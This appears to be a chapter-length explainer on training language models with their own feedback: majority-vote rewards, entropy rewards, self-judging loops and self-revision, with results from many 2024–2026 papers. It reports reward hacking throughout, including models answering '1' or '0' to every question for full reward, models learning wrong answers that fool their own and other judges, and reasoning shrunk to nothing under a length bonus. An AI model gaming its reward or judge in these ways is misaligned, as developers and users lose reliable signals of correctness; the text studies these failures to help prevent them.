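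Without a reference program, tests from another source are the next best choice. In the CodeT experiments, replacing a model's own tests with those from the stronger code-davinci-002 raised the HumanEval score of CodeGen, a 16-billion-parameter model, from 36.7% to 47.7%. The gain was only 2.6 points for code-cushman-001, which is more closely related to code-davinci-002. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from using a better one, and two models can still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way. Another model's tests can't easily replace a few edge cases written by whoever set the task. If the postage rules had included one worked example, with the price of a 2.5 kg parcel, the filter would have rejected the wrong program before the loop trained on it.

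## Rewarding agreement among the model's own answers

Many questions have no reference answer and no tests that a program could run. If they have short final answers, a developer can sample many solutions to each question and treat the most common answer as correct, as in the nine-answer example. In several experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded the most common answer raised scores on competition mathematics about as much as training on the true answers, at least early on. In some runs, accuracy then fell to almost zero, because a model that gives the same answer to every question gets as much reward as one that solves them all.

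### Self-Rewarded Training

Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), a method from 2025, is a simple version of this loop:

1. The model writes 32 solutions to a problem.
2. A program extracts the final answers and takes the most common one as the label.
3. Each solution earns 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.
4. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of the other 31 solutions from each solution's reward and adjusts the weights accordingly.
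5. The updated model writes the solutions for the next problems, and so also determines their labels.

Suppose 20 of the 32 answers agree and there is no penalty. Each of the 20 gets 1 − 19/31 = +0.39, and each of the other 12 gets −20/31 = −0.65. If only four answers agree and the other 28 are all different, the answer those four share still becomes the label, and each of the four gets 1 − 3/31 = +0.90. Basic SRT doesn't discount a weak vote, so it reinforces a solution that wins with four votes more strongly than one that wins with 20.

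The SRT researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems: MATH-12K, which is relatively easy; problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 1983 to 2023; and DAPO, a large and harder collection. They tested the model on three competitions outside the training data, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC (the American Mathematics Competitions), and compared it with a model trained on the true answers.

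On MATH-12K and the past AIME problems, SRT did about as well as training on true answers. On DAPO it also did about as well at first, but its accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed on all three competitions, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. The accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH-12K.

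A later version of the SRT paper adds synthetic reasoning tasks. It reports that the loop improves the labels as well as the answers, so each round starts with better feedback than the last. It also reports that long training still ends in a sudden and complete collapse, despite the better labels.

### One answer to every question

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered 1 to every question. One response consisted of the word "espionage", a dash and the answer 1. Always answering 1 earns full reward because the vote only compares the model's answers to the same question with each other. If all 32 answers to a problem are 1, the label is 1 and every solution matches it. Any other rule that always gives the same answer to the same question would also earn full reward, whether or not the answers are correct.

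Always giving the same answer is probably the easiest of these rules to learn. Suppose the model's answers to a hard problem are scattered and 1 wins with four votes. Training then makes the model more likely to answer 1 on other problems too, because writing 1 doesn't depend on the problem. A correct answer of 417 is useful only on its own problem. Answers to hard problems are more scattered, so a constant answer has more chances to win, which fits the early collapse on DAPO.

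The collapse had two visible signs during training. The average reward jumped towards its maximum, because the shortcut works on every question. The KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same time, because the starting model would almost never have written "espionage" in reply to a question about perfect squares. The reward already included a penalty on this divergence, but it was too weak to prevent the collapse.

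Other models learned the same shortcut while still writing coherent reasoning. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 training steps on science questions. In one, the model correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. In the other, it derived the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Both responses earned full reward.

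*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports another model that reasoned correctly and answered 0. The performance of the paper's majority-vote baseline improved briefly and then fell to nearly zero, both on MATH and on a version of DAPO. Developers therefore cannot count on SRT remaining stable on easier problems with a different model or set-up.

The vote can also lock in a wrong answer to a single question, as in the nine-answer example. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this happens in an idealised version of the loop whenever the model's most likely answer is wrong. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is named after this kind of failure.

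### Training on the test questions

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) uses the same reward to train a model on the test questions themselves, without their answers. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had the model write 64 solutions per question for the vote, then trained it with GRPO on 32 of them. They trained separately on each of four benchmarks and measured accuracy on the same questions. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the average change across the six models in their main comparison.

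| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B before | After | Average change, six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | +15.4 points |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | +20.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | +24.4 points |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | +2.4 points |

Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also improved its results on the others, so the gains weren't limited to the questions it trained on. On AMC, a smaller model ended up more accurate than a majority vote among its original answers, and its majority votes also became more accurate.

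Part of the gain probably comes from sharpening. Zuo and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness and measured 46.7% on MATH-500 for the untrained 7B model. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured 72.6% for the same model in their study of EasyRL, *Easy Samples Are All You Need*, using greedy decoding and a different prompt. Developers who want to know how much a loop has taught a model should therefore compare the trained model with the untrained one run with its best prompt and decoding settings.

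The gains from majority-vote training held up in a wider test in *CoRE* (Mehrish, 2026), averaging 20.4 points across 42 combinations of model and benchmark, each run three times. The paper's CoRE method replaces the vote count with a score that also reflects how similar the solutions' reasoning is and how confident the model was. It gained 21.7 points on average, beat the vote by up to 7.5 points in some combinations, and reached the vote's final accuracy in 54% to 70% fewer steps.

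Test-time training seems less likely to collapse, perhaps because the test sets are small. When the SRT researchers trained a model on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, it settled on one answer for nearly every problem. Once its solutions all agreed, training stopped changing the weights. The researchers suspect that this doesn't happen with a large training set because the model keeps meeting new problems on which it can gain reward by making its answers more uniform. However, accuracy levelled off quickly in test-time training, and the gain over voting with the untrained model was limited.

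### Rewards for confidence and low entropy

Some methods reward a solution without a vote, because the model was certain of each token in it or because the model's output has low entropy. This works for the same reason as the vote, if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. It also saves compute when the method needs fewer samples.

EMPO, one method of this type, rewards low entropy across the meanings of a model's sampled answers. Yu and colleagues compared it with GRPO training on 2,000 easy problems labelled with correct answers. EMPO raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.5% to 44.3%, compared with 43.3% for GRPO. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 21.4% to 23.2% with EMPO and to 23.6% with GRPO.

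A model can also earn a reward for low entropy by repeating itself, because after it has written the same phrase several times, the next repetition is highly predictable. In *Co-rewarding*, a model trained on low entropy ended up repeating a small set of tokens until it reached the length limit. The majority-vote model instead collapsed to short outputs, which are enough to state a constant answer. Training on true answers made solutions longer. A developer can therefore watch solution length for either kind of collapse, although a change in length alone doesn't show that accuracy has fallen.

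### When the most common answer is right

The correct answer wins the vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority, so voting works best when the model's mistakes are scattered. Suppose the model solves a problem 20% of the time and its wrong answers are spread evenly over 40 different numbers. Among 64 solutions, the correct answer gets about 13 votes and each wrong one gets one or two, so the correct answer almost always wins. If 30% of the solutions make the same mistake, that wrong answer wins about 87% of the time, even though the model still solves the problem 20% of the time.

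This helps explain the pattern in the TTRL results. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so careless mistakes rarely coincide. GPQA questions offer four options, so all the wrong answers fall on just three. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also started at 29.1% on GPQA, barely better than guessing, so its votes contained little information. Qwen3-8B started at 48.1% and gained 4.9 points.

*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer isn't always correct, especially on complex reasoning tasks. Reducing dozens of solutions to their most frequent answer also discards any information in the other answers.

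Agreement is a poor guide when a question has several good answers. *MS-TTRL* (2026) studies problems with more than one valid solution, where the ordinary vote rewards the most frequent solution and treats the rest as wrong. If a model produces three sound proofs equally often, repeated training will tend to favor one of them by chance. Essays, plans and pieces of advice hardly ever match exactly. A developer could group similar texts and reward the largest group, but this would favor the texts most typical of the model, which aren't necessarily the best.

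### EasyRL and the order of the problems

The strongest evidence that decline is not inevitable comes from EasyRL, a method Yu and colleagues propose. They took 20,000 mathematics problems rated from 1 to 10 for difficulty, kept the true answers for 2,000 easier ones (rated 3.0 to 4.5), and removed them from 18,000 harder ones (rated 5.0 and above). After training with GRPO on the labelled problems, the model attempted each unlabelled problem twice. If the two answers agreed, that answer became the pseudo-label. For the most promising 30% of the remaining problems, the model looked at its conflicting answers and either chose one or solved the problem again. The rest waited for the next round. Each round trained the model on the new pseudo-labels and the 2,000 true answers.

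The next table shows the share of correct pseudo-labels over the whole unlabelled set and on the problems newly selected in each later round.

| Model | All, round 1 | All, round 2 | All, round 3 | New, round 2 | New, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.9% | 37.1% | 38.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1% | 46.0% | 46.5% | 29.5% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.7% | 24.4% | 25.3% | 18.4% | 13.9% |

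The labels improved overall in every round, but the loop was running out of problems it could label well. By round 3, about six in seven of the newly added labels were wrong. The 7B model's average on the five mathematics benchmarks still rose, from 45.3% after the first round to 46.6% and then 50.6%.

Wrong labels may do less harm than those numbers suggest. On a hard problem, the model's answers often vary widely, so a wrong label may match none of the eight solutions the model writes in training. If all eight are in the right format, they then earn the same reward, and the problem has no effect on the weights. A wrong label does harm when the model often gives that answer.

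Yu and colleagues emphasise that EasyRL's average of 50.6% beat the 49.5% from GRPO with all 20,000 true answers. This small lead is weak evidence that EasyRL is better, because it depends on two extra problems solved on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems but counts for a fifth of the average. Without those two, EasyRL would have been slightly behind. The 1.5B model's gain on science questions is also hard to interpret. Its accuracy rose from 1.5% to 19.4% on a four-option exam where guessing would give 25%, so most of the gain may come from learning to state an option in the expected format.

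Choosing which problems to label mattered more than working through them gradually. The full method gave the 7B model an average of 47.2% over six benchmarks. This fell to 43.3% without the selection step, 45.6% with only one round of pseudo-labels, and 43.7% without the supervised warm-up. EasyRL is therefore good evidence that agreement can extend a base of true answers to harder problems, but weaker evidence about loops that have no true answers. In a longer run, the 1.5B model's average levelled off at 40.4% in round 4 and slipped to 39.5% in round 5, a drop that could be due to chance on such small tests.

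### Preventing the collapse

The SRT researchers tried three remedies on DAPO. One was to set aside 1% of the problems, with true answers, to measure accuracy, and to stop training when accuracy peaked. Accuracy on all the held-out competitions peaked at nearly the same step, so any of them could have been used to decide when to stop. Early stopping saves the best version of the model, but that version still has the wrong answers it learned before the peak.

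Another fix was to freeze the labels. The starting model's majority answer to each problem served as the label throughout training. This removes most of the reward for giving the same answer to every problem. If 2% of the frozen labels are 1, always answering 1 earns an average reward of only 0.02. Training became much more stable and reached about the same accuracy as SRT. Frozen labels can't drift as the model changes, but they can't improve either, so the starting model's wrong majority answers are never corrected.

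The third approach was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. The researchers selected these either by how often the starting model was right, which requires true answers, or by how strongly its answers agreed. Neither version collapsed in three passes through the data, and both performed nearly as well as training on the whole set with true answers. The reward quickly reached about 0.9 and stayed there, so a high reward alone doesn't indicate a collapse. The model may have had too little left to gain from a shortcut, and the researchers accept that it could still collapse with more training.

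Later methods adjust the training to the strength of each vote. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates where the answers are divided, and matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 tests. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong, and marks some other answers as probably wrong, which narrows the search without committing the model to one answer. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu et al. (2026) penalise overconfident answers and give less weight to problems with little agreement, and report results close to those from training on true answers. These methods mostly protect against weak votes, and none of them stops a confident wrong majority.

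Asking the same question in different words may catch some of those errors if they depend on the wording, but a misconception that persists across wordings would still go undetected. The published version of *Co-Rewarding* (Zhang et al., 2026), which uses reworded questions, reports an average improvement of 3.31% over other self-rewarding methods. On GSM8K, one of its models reached 94.01%, higher than when trained with true answers.

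A small number of true answers can be more useful if used for training, not just measurement. Using 200 labelled problems, EasyRL brought the 7B model to 47.4% on the five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.8% for GRPO on the same problems. The labelled problems were the easy ones, which take people the least effort to answer. Training rewards correct answers to these problems in every round, so a model that gave the same answer to everything would lose reward on them.

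## Using the model as the judge of its own answers

In open-ended work such as writing and advice, two good answers rarely match word for word, so a vote can't choose between them. Developers can instead use a judge that scores each answer without a reference answer. If the judge is the model that wrote the answers, the training loop has no outside check. Such loops have raised scores on open-ended benchmarks, although other models usually assigned those scores too. On tasks with known answers, researchers have found that the same training can teach a model to write wrong answers that judges accept more readily.

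### Self-Rewarding and Meta-Rewarding

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, described the loop that later work builds on. One round has four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests, and the model in training writes four answers to each.
2. The model in training scores each answer out of 5, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times and averages the scores.
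3. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each request become a pair, unless their scores are equal.
4. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a training method that works on such pairs, makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other.

Before the model began training on its own judgements, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 answers written by people and 1,630 grading examples that agreed with people's rankings. They count this as the first of three iterations, so the model trained on its own judgements only twice. They tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 requests against GPT-4 Turbo's. The win rate was 9.9% after the initial fine-tuning, 15.4% after one round of self-judging and 20.4% after two.

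GPT-4 did the grading, so these gains show that another language model rated the answers higher. The average answer also more than doubled in length, and judges tend to favor long answers. In a blind comparison of answers to 50 requests, the researchers also preferred the later versions. However, the model got slightly worse on tests with fixed answers. Between the first and third iterations, its score fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8K and from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also describes earlier self-rewarding methods as weak in mathematics.

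People and other models contributed more to this loop than its name suggests. Before training on any grading examples, the model agreed with people about which of two answers was better 65.1% of the time. Training on these examples raised agreement to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-judging added only three more points. Claude 2, another company's model, compared saved versions of the model to decide when to stop each training run.

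*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to improve the model's judging as well as its answers. The model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, scored each answer 11 times. It then acted as a "meta-judge", comparing two of its own written judgements of the same answer and picking the better one. In the first two of four rounds, it trained on those choices as well as on its preferred answers. To keep answers from getting longer, the researchers chose the shortest answer among those with similarly high scores.

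With the meta-judge, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, again graded by GPT-4, rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. Without it, the same loop reached 35.5%. Training the judge helped less than it appears from these figures. On pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the judge from the loop without a meta-judge and 50% for guessing.

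The meta-judge also developed a bias that reinforced itself. It preferred the more generous of two judgements 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. The judge therefore learned to score generously, and its average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. Scores bunched near 5 carry little information about which answer is better, and the researchers report that the judge became less able to tell answers apart. They also report that a growing preference for whichever judgement came first held back the third round of training.

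An outside judge can give worse results. When the researchers replaced the model's scores with those of Starling-RM-34B, a larger model trained specifically to score answers, the win rate after the first round was 24.6% instead of 27.9%. They suspect the larger model favored long answers.

### Self-preference

A judge may also rate its own model's answers too highly, which researchers call self-preference. It is hard to measure because a good model's answers may deserve high ratings. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, handles this by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

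bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

If outside judges give an answer an average rank of 3.4, where 1 is best, and the model that wrote it ranks it 2, the bias is 1.4. Writing strong answers does not by itself make a model look biased on this measure, because outside judges rank those answers highly too.

Outside judges can share preferences that people don't have, so *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compares each judge with human labels. It measures how much more often the judge prefers a related model's answers than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six unrelated judges. The result was positive for most pairs of judge and model, so some of the preference doesn't reflect quality as people see it.

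Self-preference isn't universal, however. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) compared answers of equal quality and found that eight models favored their own, nine favored the other answer and three showed almost no bias. Scores ranged from −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, where zero means no bias. Because even the direction of the bias varies, a developer has to measure it for the particular judge.

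One proposed cause of self-preference is that a model finds text like its own more predictable. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were about equally predictable to the judge. Among the most predictable answers, the self-preference ratio, which is 1 when there is no bias, was still 1.48 on programming tasks but only 1.03 on health questions. On both, self-preference grew with the length of the answer. Using a related model as the judge may not remove the bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges of text and images, found a positive bias in nine of 12 pairings between different models based on Qwen.

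When every candidate answer comes from the same model, the judge can add the same bonus to each one, such as half a point, without changing which rank best and worst. The bonus matters when the candidates include answers from people or other models, or when the loop keeps every answer above a fixed score. A judge with no overall preference for its own answers can still miss its own mistakes.

### Training a model to convince its own judge

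Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, ran a self-judging loop on GSM8K, where every question has a known answer. Neither the judge nor the training used those answers. Zhou calls them a "hidden anchor" and uses them to measure accuracy and compare it with the judge's pass rate.

In each round, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, and the same model accepted or rejected each one. DPO then trained it to prefer accepted answers over rejected ones. The model had to answer in a fixed format without its usual long reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. On 1,319 test questions, over three runs, the average share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. Runs of five rounds, checked on a smaller set of questions, ended with the same pattern.

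The gap between the two figures follows from the purity calculation. With a for accuracy, t for the true-positive rate and f for the false-positive rate, the judge accepts a share at + (1 − a)f of all answers. Subtracting a gives

gap = (1 − a)f − a(1 − t)

where 1 − t is the false-negative rate. In one of the runs, t stayed at about 0.96 while f rose from 0.651 to 0.906. Combining these rates with the accuracy figures gives the following for every 1,000 answers:

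| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 209 | 202 |
| Correct answers accepted | 201 | 195 |
| Wrong answers | 791 | 798 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 515 | 723 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 72% | 79% |

After training, about four in five accepted answers were wrong. The three-run averages give a similar result, with at most about 22% of accepted answers (20.2 of every 93.8) possibly correct.

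The judge passed the t > f test at the start. But almost all the answers it rejected were wrong, and most of those it accepted were wrong too. Most training pairs therefore probably compared two wrong answers. Such pairs can only teach the model to make the kind of mistake the judge misses, not to answer correctly.

The answers changed as well as the judge. When Zhou froze the judge at its starting weights, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89% on a set of 128 questions. The accepted wrong answers were shorter on average than before and neatly laid out, with errors in the arithmetic.

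Judges that were not used in the training also accepted more of them. The next table shows one of the runs. In its last row, an answer passes only if the Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma judges all accept it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | t − f, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65.1% | 90.6% | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.270 | 0.082 |
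| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.207 | 0.051 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| All three families | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.311 | 0.086 |

The panel of judges from three model families barely improved on its strictest member, Llama, because the judges made many of the same mistakes. They unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected from independent judges with the same error rates. When the panel's verdict served as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed all three judges rose from 41% to 73%, and the share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that had no part in the reward rose from 56% to 85%.

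Zhou repeated the training with known answers in place of the judge's verdicts. The judge's inflation disappeared, so the reward had caused it, not DPO itself. But accuracy rose by only 3 percentage points, so the model could learn little under these conditions even from a perfect reward. The flat accuracy in the self-judging loop is therefore weak evidence that self-judging can't improve a model with more room to learn.

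The low accuracy also made a large gap possible. When Qwen3-4B reasoned in writing, its accuracy started at 0.836, and the gap after training was 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the gap was slightly negative. Zhou describes 1 − a as a falsifiable upper bound on the gap, but no experiment could violate it, because a pass rate can't exceed 1. The bound is still useful because it shows that a judge can do the most damage on hard problems, where developers most want a model to improve.

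The inflation doesn't occur every time. With Gemma-3-12B as both the model and the judge, it appeared in three of five runs, so a developer who ran the loop once might have seen nothing wrong. It can also occur without any training. On programming problems, choosing the judge's favorite of 16 attempts instead of a random one widened the gap between the judge's pass rate and the true pass rate from 0.20 to 0.59. The chosen programs were hardly better, passing the hidden tests 29% of the time instead of 27%.

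### Committing to an answer first

Telling the judge to work more carefully had little effect. When Zhou instructed it to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if it was uncertain, it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. In another version, the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate answer, which passed only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of the wrong answers, even though it could see the candidate answer the whole time.

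This works because a persuasive explanation no longer earns a pass. A wrong answer gets through only if the judge arrives at the same wrong answer. If the judge works independently and solves a share s of the problems, then

f ≤ 1 − s

Qwen3-4B solved about 93% of these problems when working on its own, which puts the limit at 0.07. When the judge was told to solve the problem first, the rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the candidate answer must have influenced its verdict. Developers can run the same check on their own judge if they have some problems with known answers.

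The judge had a large advantage in this experiment. It reasoned through the problems and solved 93% of them, while the model it judged had to answer without its usual reasoning and got about 20% right. In an ordinary loop, both would work under the same conditions, and having the judge commit to its own answer first would amount to a second vote. In the nine-answer example, a judge with the same tendencies as the model would accept the right answer 40% of the time and the popular wrong one 60% of the time, so training would push the model towards the wrong answer.

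The judge's ability also mattered on programming problems, where the judge committed to its own solution. When a judge with 8 billion parameters chose among 16 attempts, committing first narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227. For a judge with 1.7 billion parameters, which usually got its own solution wrong, committing first widened the gap from 0.588 to 0.637.

When used as a training reward, the matching rule accepted none of about 380 wrong answers over three runs, but accuracy stayed about the same. A strict judge can keep a model from learning to get wrong answers accepted and still not teach it anything new.

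The method depends on answers that match exactly. A judge could write its own letter of complaint before reading the model's, but the two would never be identical, and rewarding similarity has the same drawback as in a vote. Zhou suggests that the judge could commit to a rubric, a list of grading criteria, but leaves this for future work. For the letter, the rubric might require the order number, the date, the amount and a clear request. Writing it first would prevent the judge from adjusting its criteria to suit the letter, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken criterion. If the model believes that customers have 14 days to complain when they have 30, its rubric would reward letters that give the wrong deadline. A developer can have the judge state facts like this one without seeing the letter, but tone and persuasiveness have no single answer to commit to.

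### Late collapse and a few true answers

Self-judging can also work well for a long time before it fails. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, had Qwen3-4B-Base solve GSM8K problems, then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to more than 90% over six runs, closely tracking that of a model they trained on the true answers.

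This result looks very different from Zhou's on the same benchmark, but the model had more room to improve. It could write out its reasoning, and it already had most of the ability it needed. Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) measured 87.0% for the same untrained model with their own set-up in *J-Zero*. Much of the rise from 30% therefore probably came from learning to use existing skills and present answers in the expected form, as in sharpening.

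When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The solutions became formulaic. Some repeated the final answer many times, and others contained phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four different models made the reward smoother but didn't prevent the collapse.

Showing the judge the true answer on 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable, and showing it on 1% allowed only a slight decline. The model in training couldn't know which prompts these were. Rentschler and Roberts think the true answers anchor the judge's idea of correctness, but the logarithm in the reward may also help explain why so few were enough. Suppose a persuasive wrong solution gets a "Yes" with probability 0.99 and a plain correct one with probability 0.95. The wrong solution's reward is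 then higher by ln 0.99 − ln 0.95, or about 0.04. If the judge can see the true answer, the wrong solution might get a "Yes" with probability only 0.001, which makes its reward about 6.9 lower than the correct one's. If the judge sees the true answer on 1 prompt in 100, the average loss is about 0.07 per prompt, which is more than the gain from persuasion. If the reward were the plain probability, the average loss would be only about 0.01 per prompt, and the persuasive wrong solution would still get more reward overall.

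The researchers ran this test with a small model on grade-school mathematics, so 1% won't necessarily work for other models or tasks. For essays, a developer would first have to decide what counts as a true answer.

A judge can also detect flaws that a comparison with the true answer misses. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the training prompt. Models rewarded for correct answers learned to justify whatever answer the prompt contained, even a wrong one. The researchers prevented this by asking the judge whether the solution followed logically from the question, even if its answer was wrong. The model trained this way scored over 80% on prompts that contained planted answers.

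Training with both true answers and a judge that checked whether the supplied text supported the answer gave mixed results on reading comprehension. Compared with training on true answers alone, adding the judge raised accuracy from 61.8% to 70.4% on FaithEval-Counterfactual, which tests whether a model follows a text that contradicts what it has learned. But average accuracy on the kinds of questions used in training fell from 62.1% to 57.0%, mostly because accuracy on one dataset, DROP, fell from 50.7% to 24.2%.

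### Training the judge inside the loop

A judge that never changes can also limit improvement, because the model eventually learns every distinction the judge can make. Meta-Rewarding updated the judge with its own preferences, and the judge's scores drifted upwards. Chu and colleagues instead update the judge on pairs of answers ranked by how each answer was produced.

J-Zero has a challenger that writes tasks, a solver that answers them and a judge that scores the answers. The judge learns from two kinds of answer pairs. In one, the solver's answer counts as better than the challenger's, because only the solver trains on answering. In the other, the solver answers parts of a task separately, the challenger combines those answers, and the combined answer counts as better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

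These labels are assumptions, so Chu and colleagues compared them with the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.8. In the first round, Claude agreed that the solver's answer was better than the challenger's in 87.9% of comparisons, but this fell to about 66% as the tasks became harder. Claude preferred the combined answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, and less than half the time until the fourth, so many of the labels the judge first trained on were probably backwards. Agreement on the combined answer rose to between 70% and 80% once the solver could handle the parts reliably.

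J-Zero still improved for ten rounds, while a version with a frozen judge levelled off after about three. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the average on benchmarks with checkable answers rose from 44.9 to 54.4 with J-Zero and to 52.7 with the frozen judge. On open-ended benchmarks, it rose from 9.6 to 20.8 with J-Zero and to 16.4 with the frozen judge. Most of the gain therefore came without updating the judge, though updating it contributed more on the open-ended tasks. The judge began as a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data. Chu and colleagues also used the benchmark scores to choose which version of each model to report, so a developer without those scores might stop training at a worse point.

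Training against a judge can damage behavior that the judge doesn't score, even when the judge is a strong, separate model. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) trained a model for English and eight Indian languages against a judge with 26 billion parameters. The judge had learned from preferences labelled by another model and had beaten a model nine times its size on a benchmark for judges. Training against it raised the model's score by 13.2 points on programming problems and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam. But on questions that ask for a short phrase from a text, scores for word overlap with the correct phrase fell by 24 to 38 points. The model usually still found the phrase but put it inside a sentence. The damage to translation was worse, as the share of translations into English that used the right script fell from 98.6% to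 24.5%, and the model often copied the original instead.

Raj and colleagues recovered 81% of what the model had lost by training it to imitate its version from before training with the judge. This repair requires keeping the older version and knowing what to compare. The judge saw only the model's final answers, not its reasoning. When the researchers added a bonus for the shortest reasoning, its average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero while the judge's score kept improving. They eventually removed the bonus and penalized only reasoning that exceeded a generous limit.

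## Asking the model to criticise and revise an answer

A model can also use its judgement of its own work to revise an answer without changing its weights. It answers, criticises the answer, writes a revised version and repeats. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information between passes, such as a test result, a looked-up fact or a comment from a person. A pass can replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the user receives the last version.

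### When another pass helps

Let a be the share of answers that are right before a pass, e the share of right answers that the pass breaks, and c the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

new accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)c

This is higher than a only if (1 − a)c > ae, which means

c/e > a/(1 − a)

Suppose a model's accuracy is a = 70%, and a revision pass breaks e = 10% of its right answers and repairs c = 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the pass breaks 7 of the 70 right ones and repairs 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so accuracy falls to 69%. The repair rate is twice the breaking rate, but it would have to be 2.33 times as high to keep accuracy at 70%. If the rates stay the same, accuracy falls to 68.3% after a second pass and eventually settles at c/(c + e), about 67%, where repairs and breakages balance. With the same rates, a model that started at 50% would climb to 67%. A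 pass therefore helps a model whose accuracy is below c/(c + e) and harms one above it.

Revision can more easily lower a model's accuracy when that accuracy is already high. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out that the break-even ratio is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a pass that breaks more than one in 19 of the right answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

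Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, used the same recurrence to predict the results of several passes from rates measured in one. The predictions closely matched the results of eight models over five passes on eight benchmarks. The researchers' prompt only asked the question again, so the finding may not apply to loops that include a written critique.

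### Measured rates

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested revision with 29 open-weight models on three benchmarks. Revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 model-benchmark pairs. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested newer commercial models as well and found gains on most tasks. The table gives e and c for some of their results, and the level at which accuracy would settle if those rates stayed constant.

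| Model and task | First answer | e | c | After one pass | c/(c + e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 19% | 35% | 43.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 79.5% | 4% | 48% | 86.1% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 89.3% | 5% | 35% | 88.2% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (logic formulas) | 75.6% | 0% | 74% | 93.6% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH (multiple-choice reasoning) | 35.0% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% | 34% |
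| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH (multiple-choice reasoning) | 84.0% | 3% | 25% | 85.1% | 88% |

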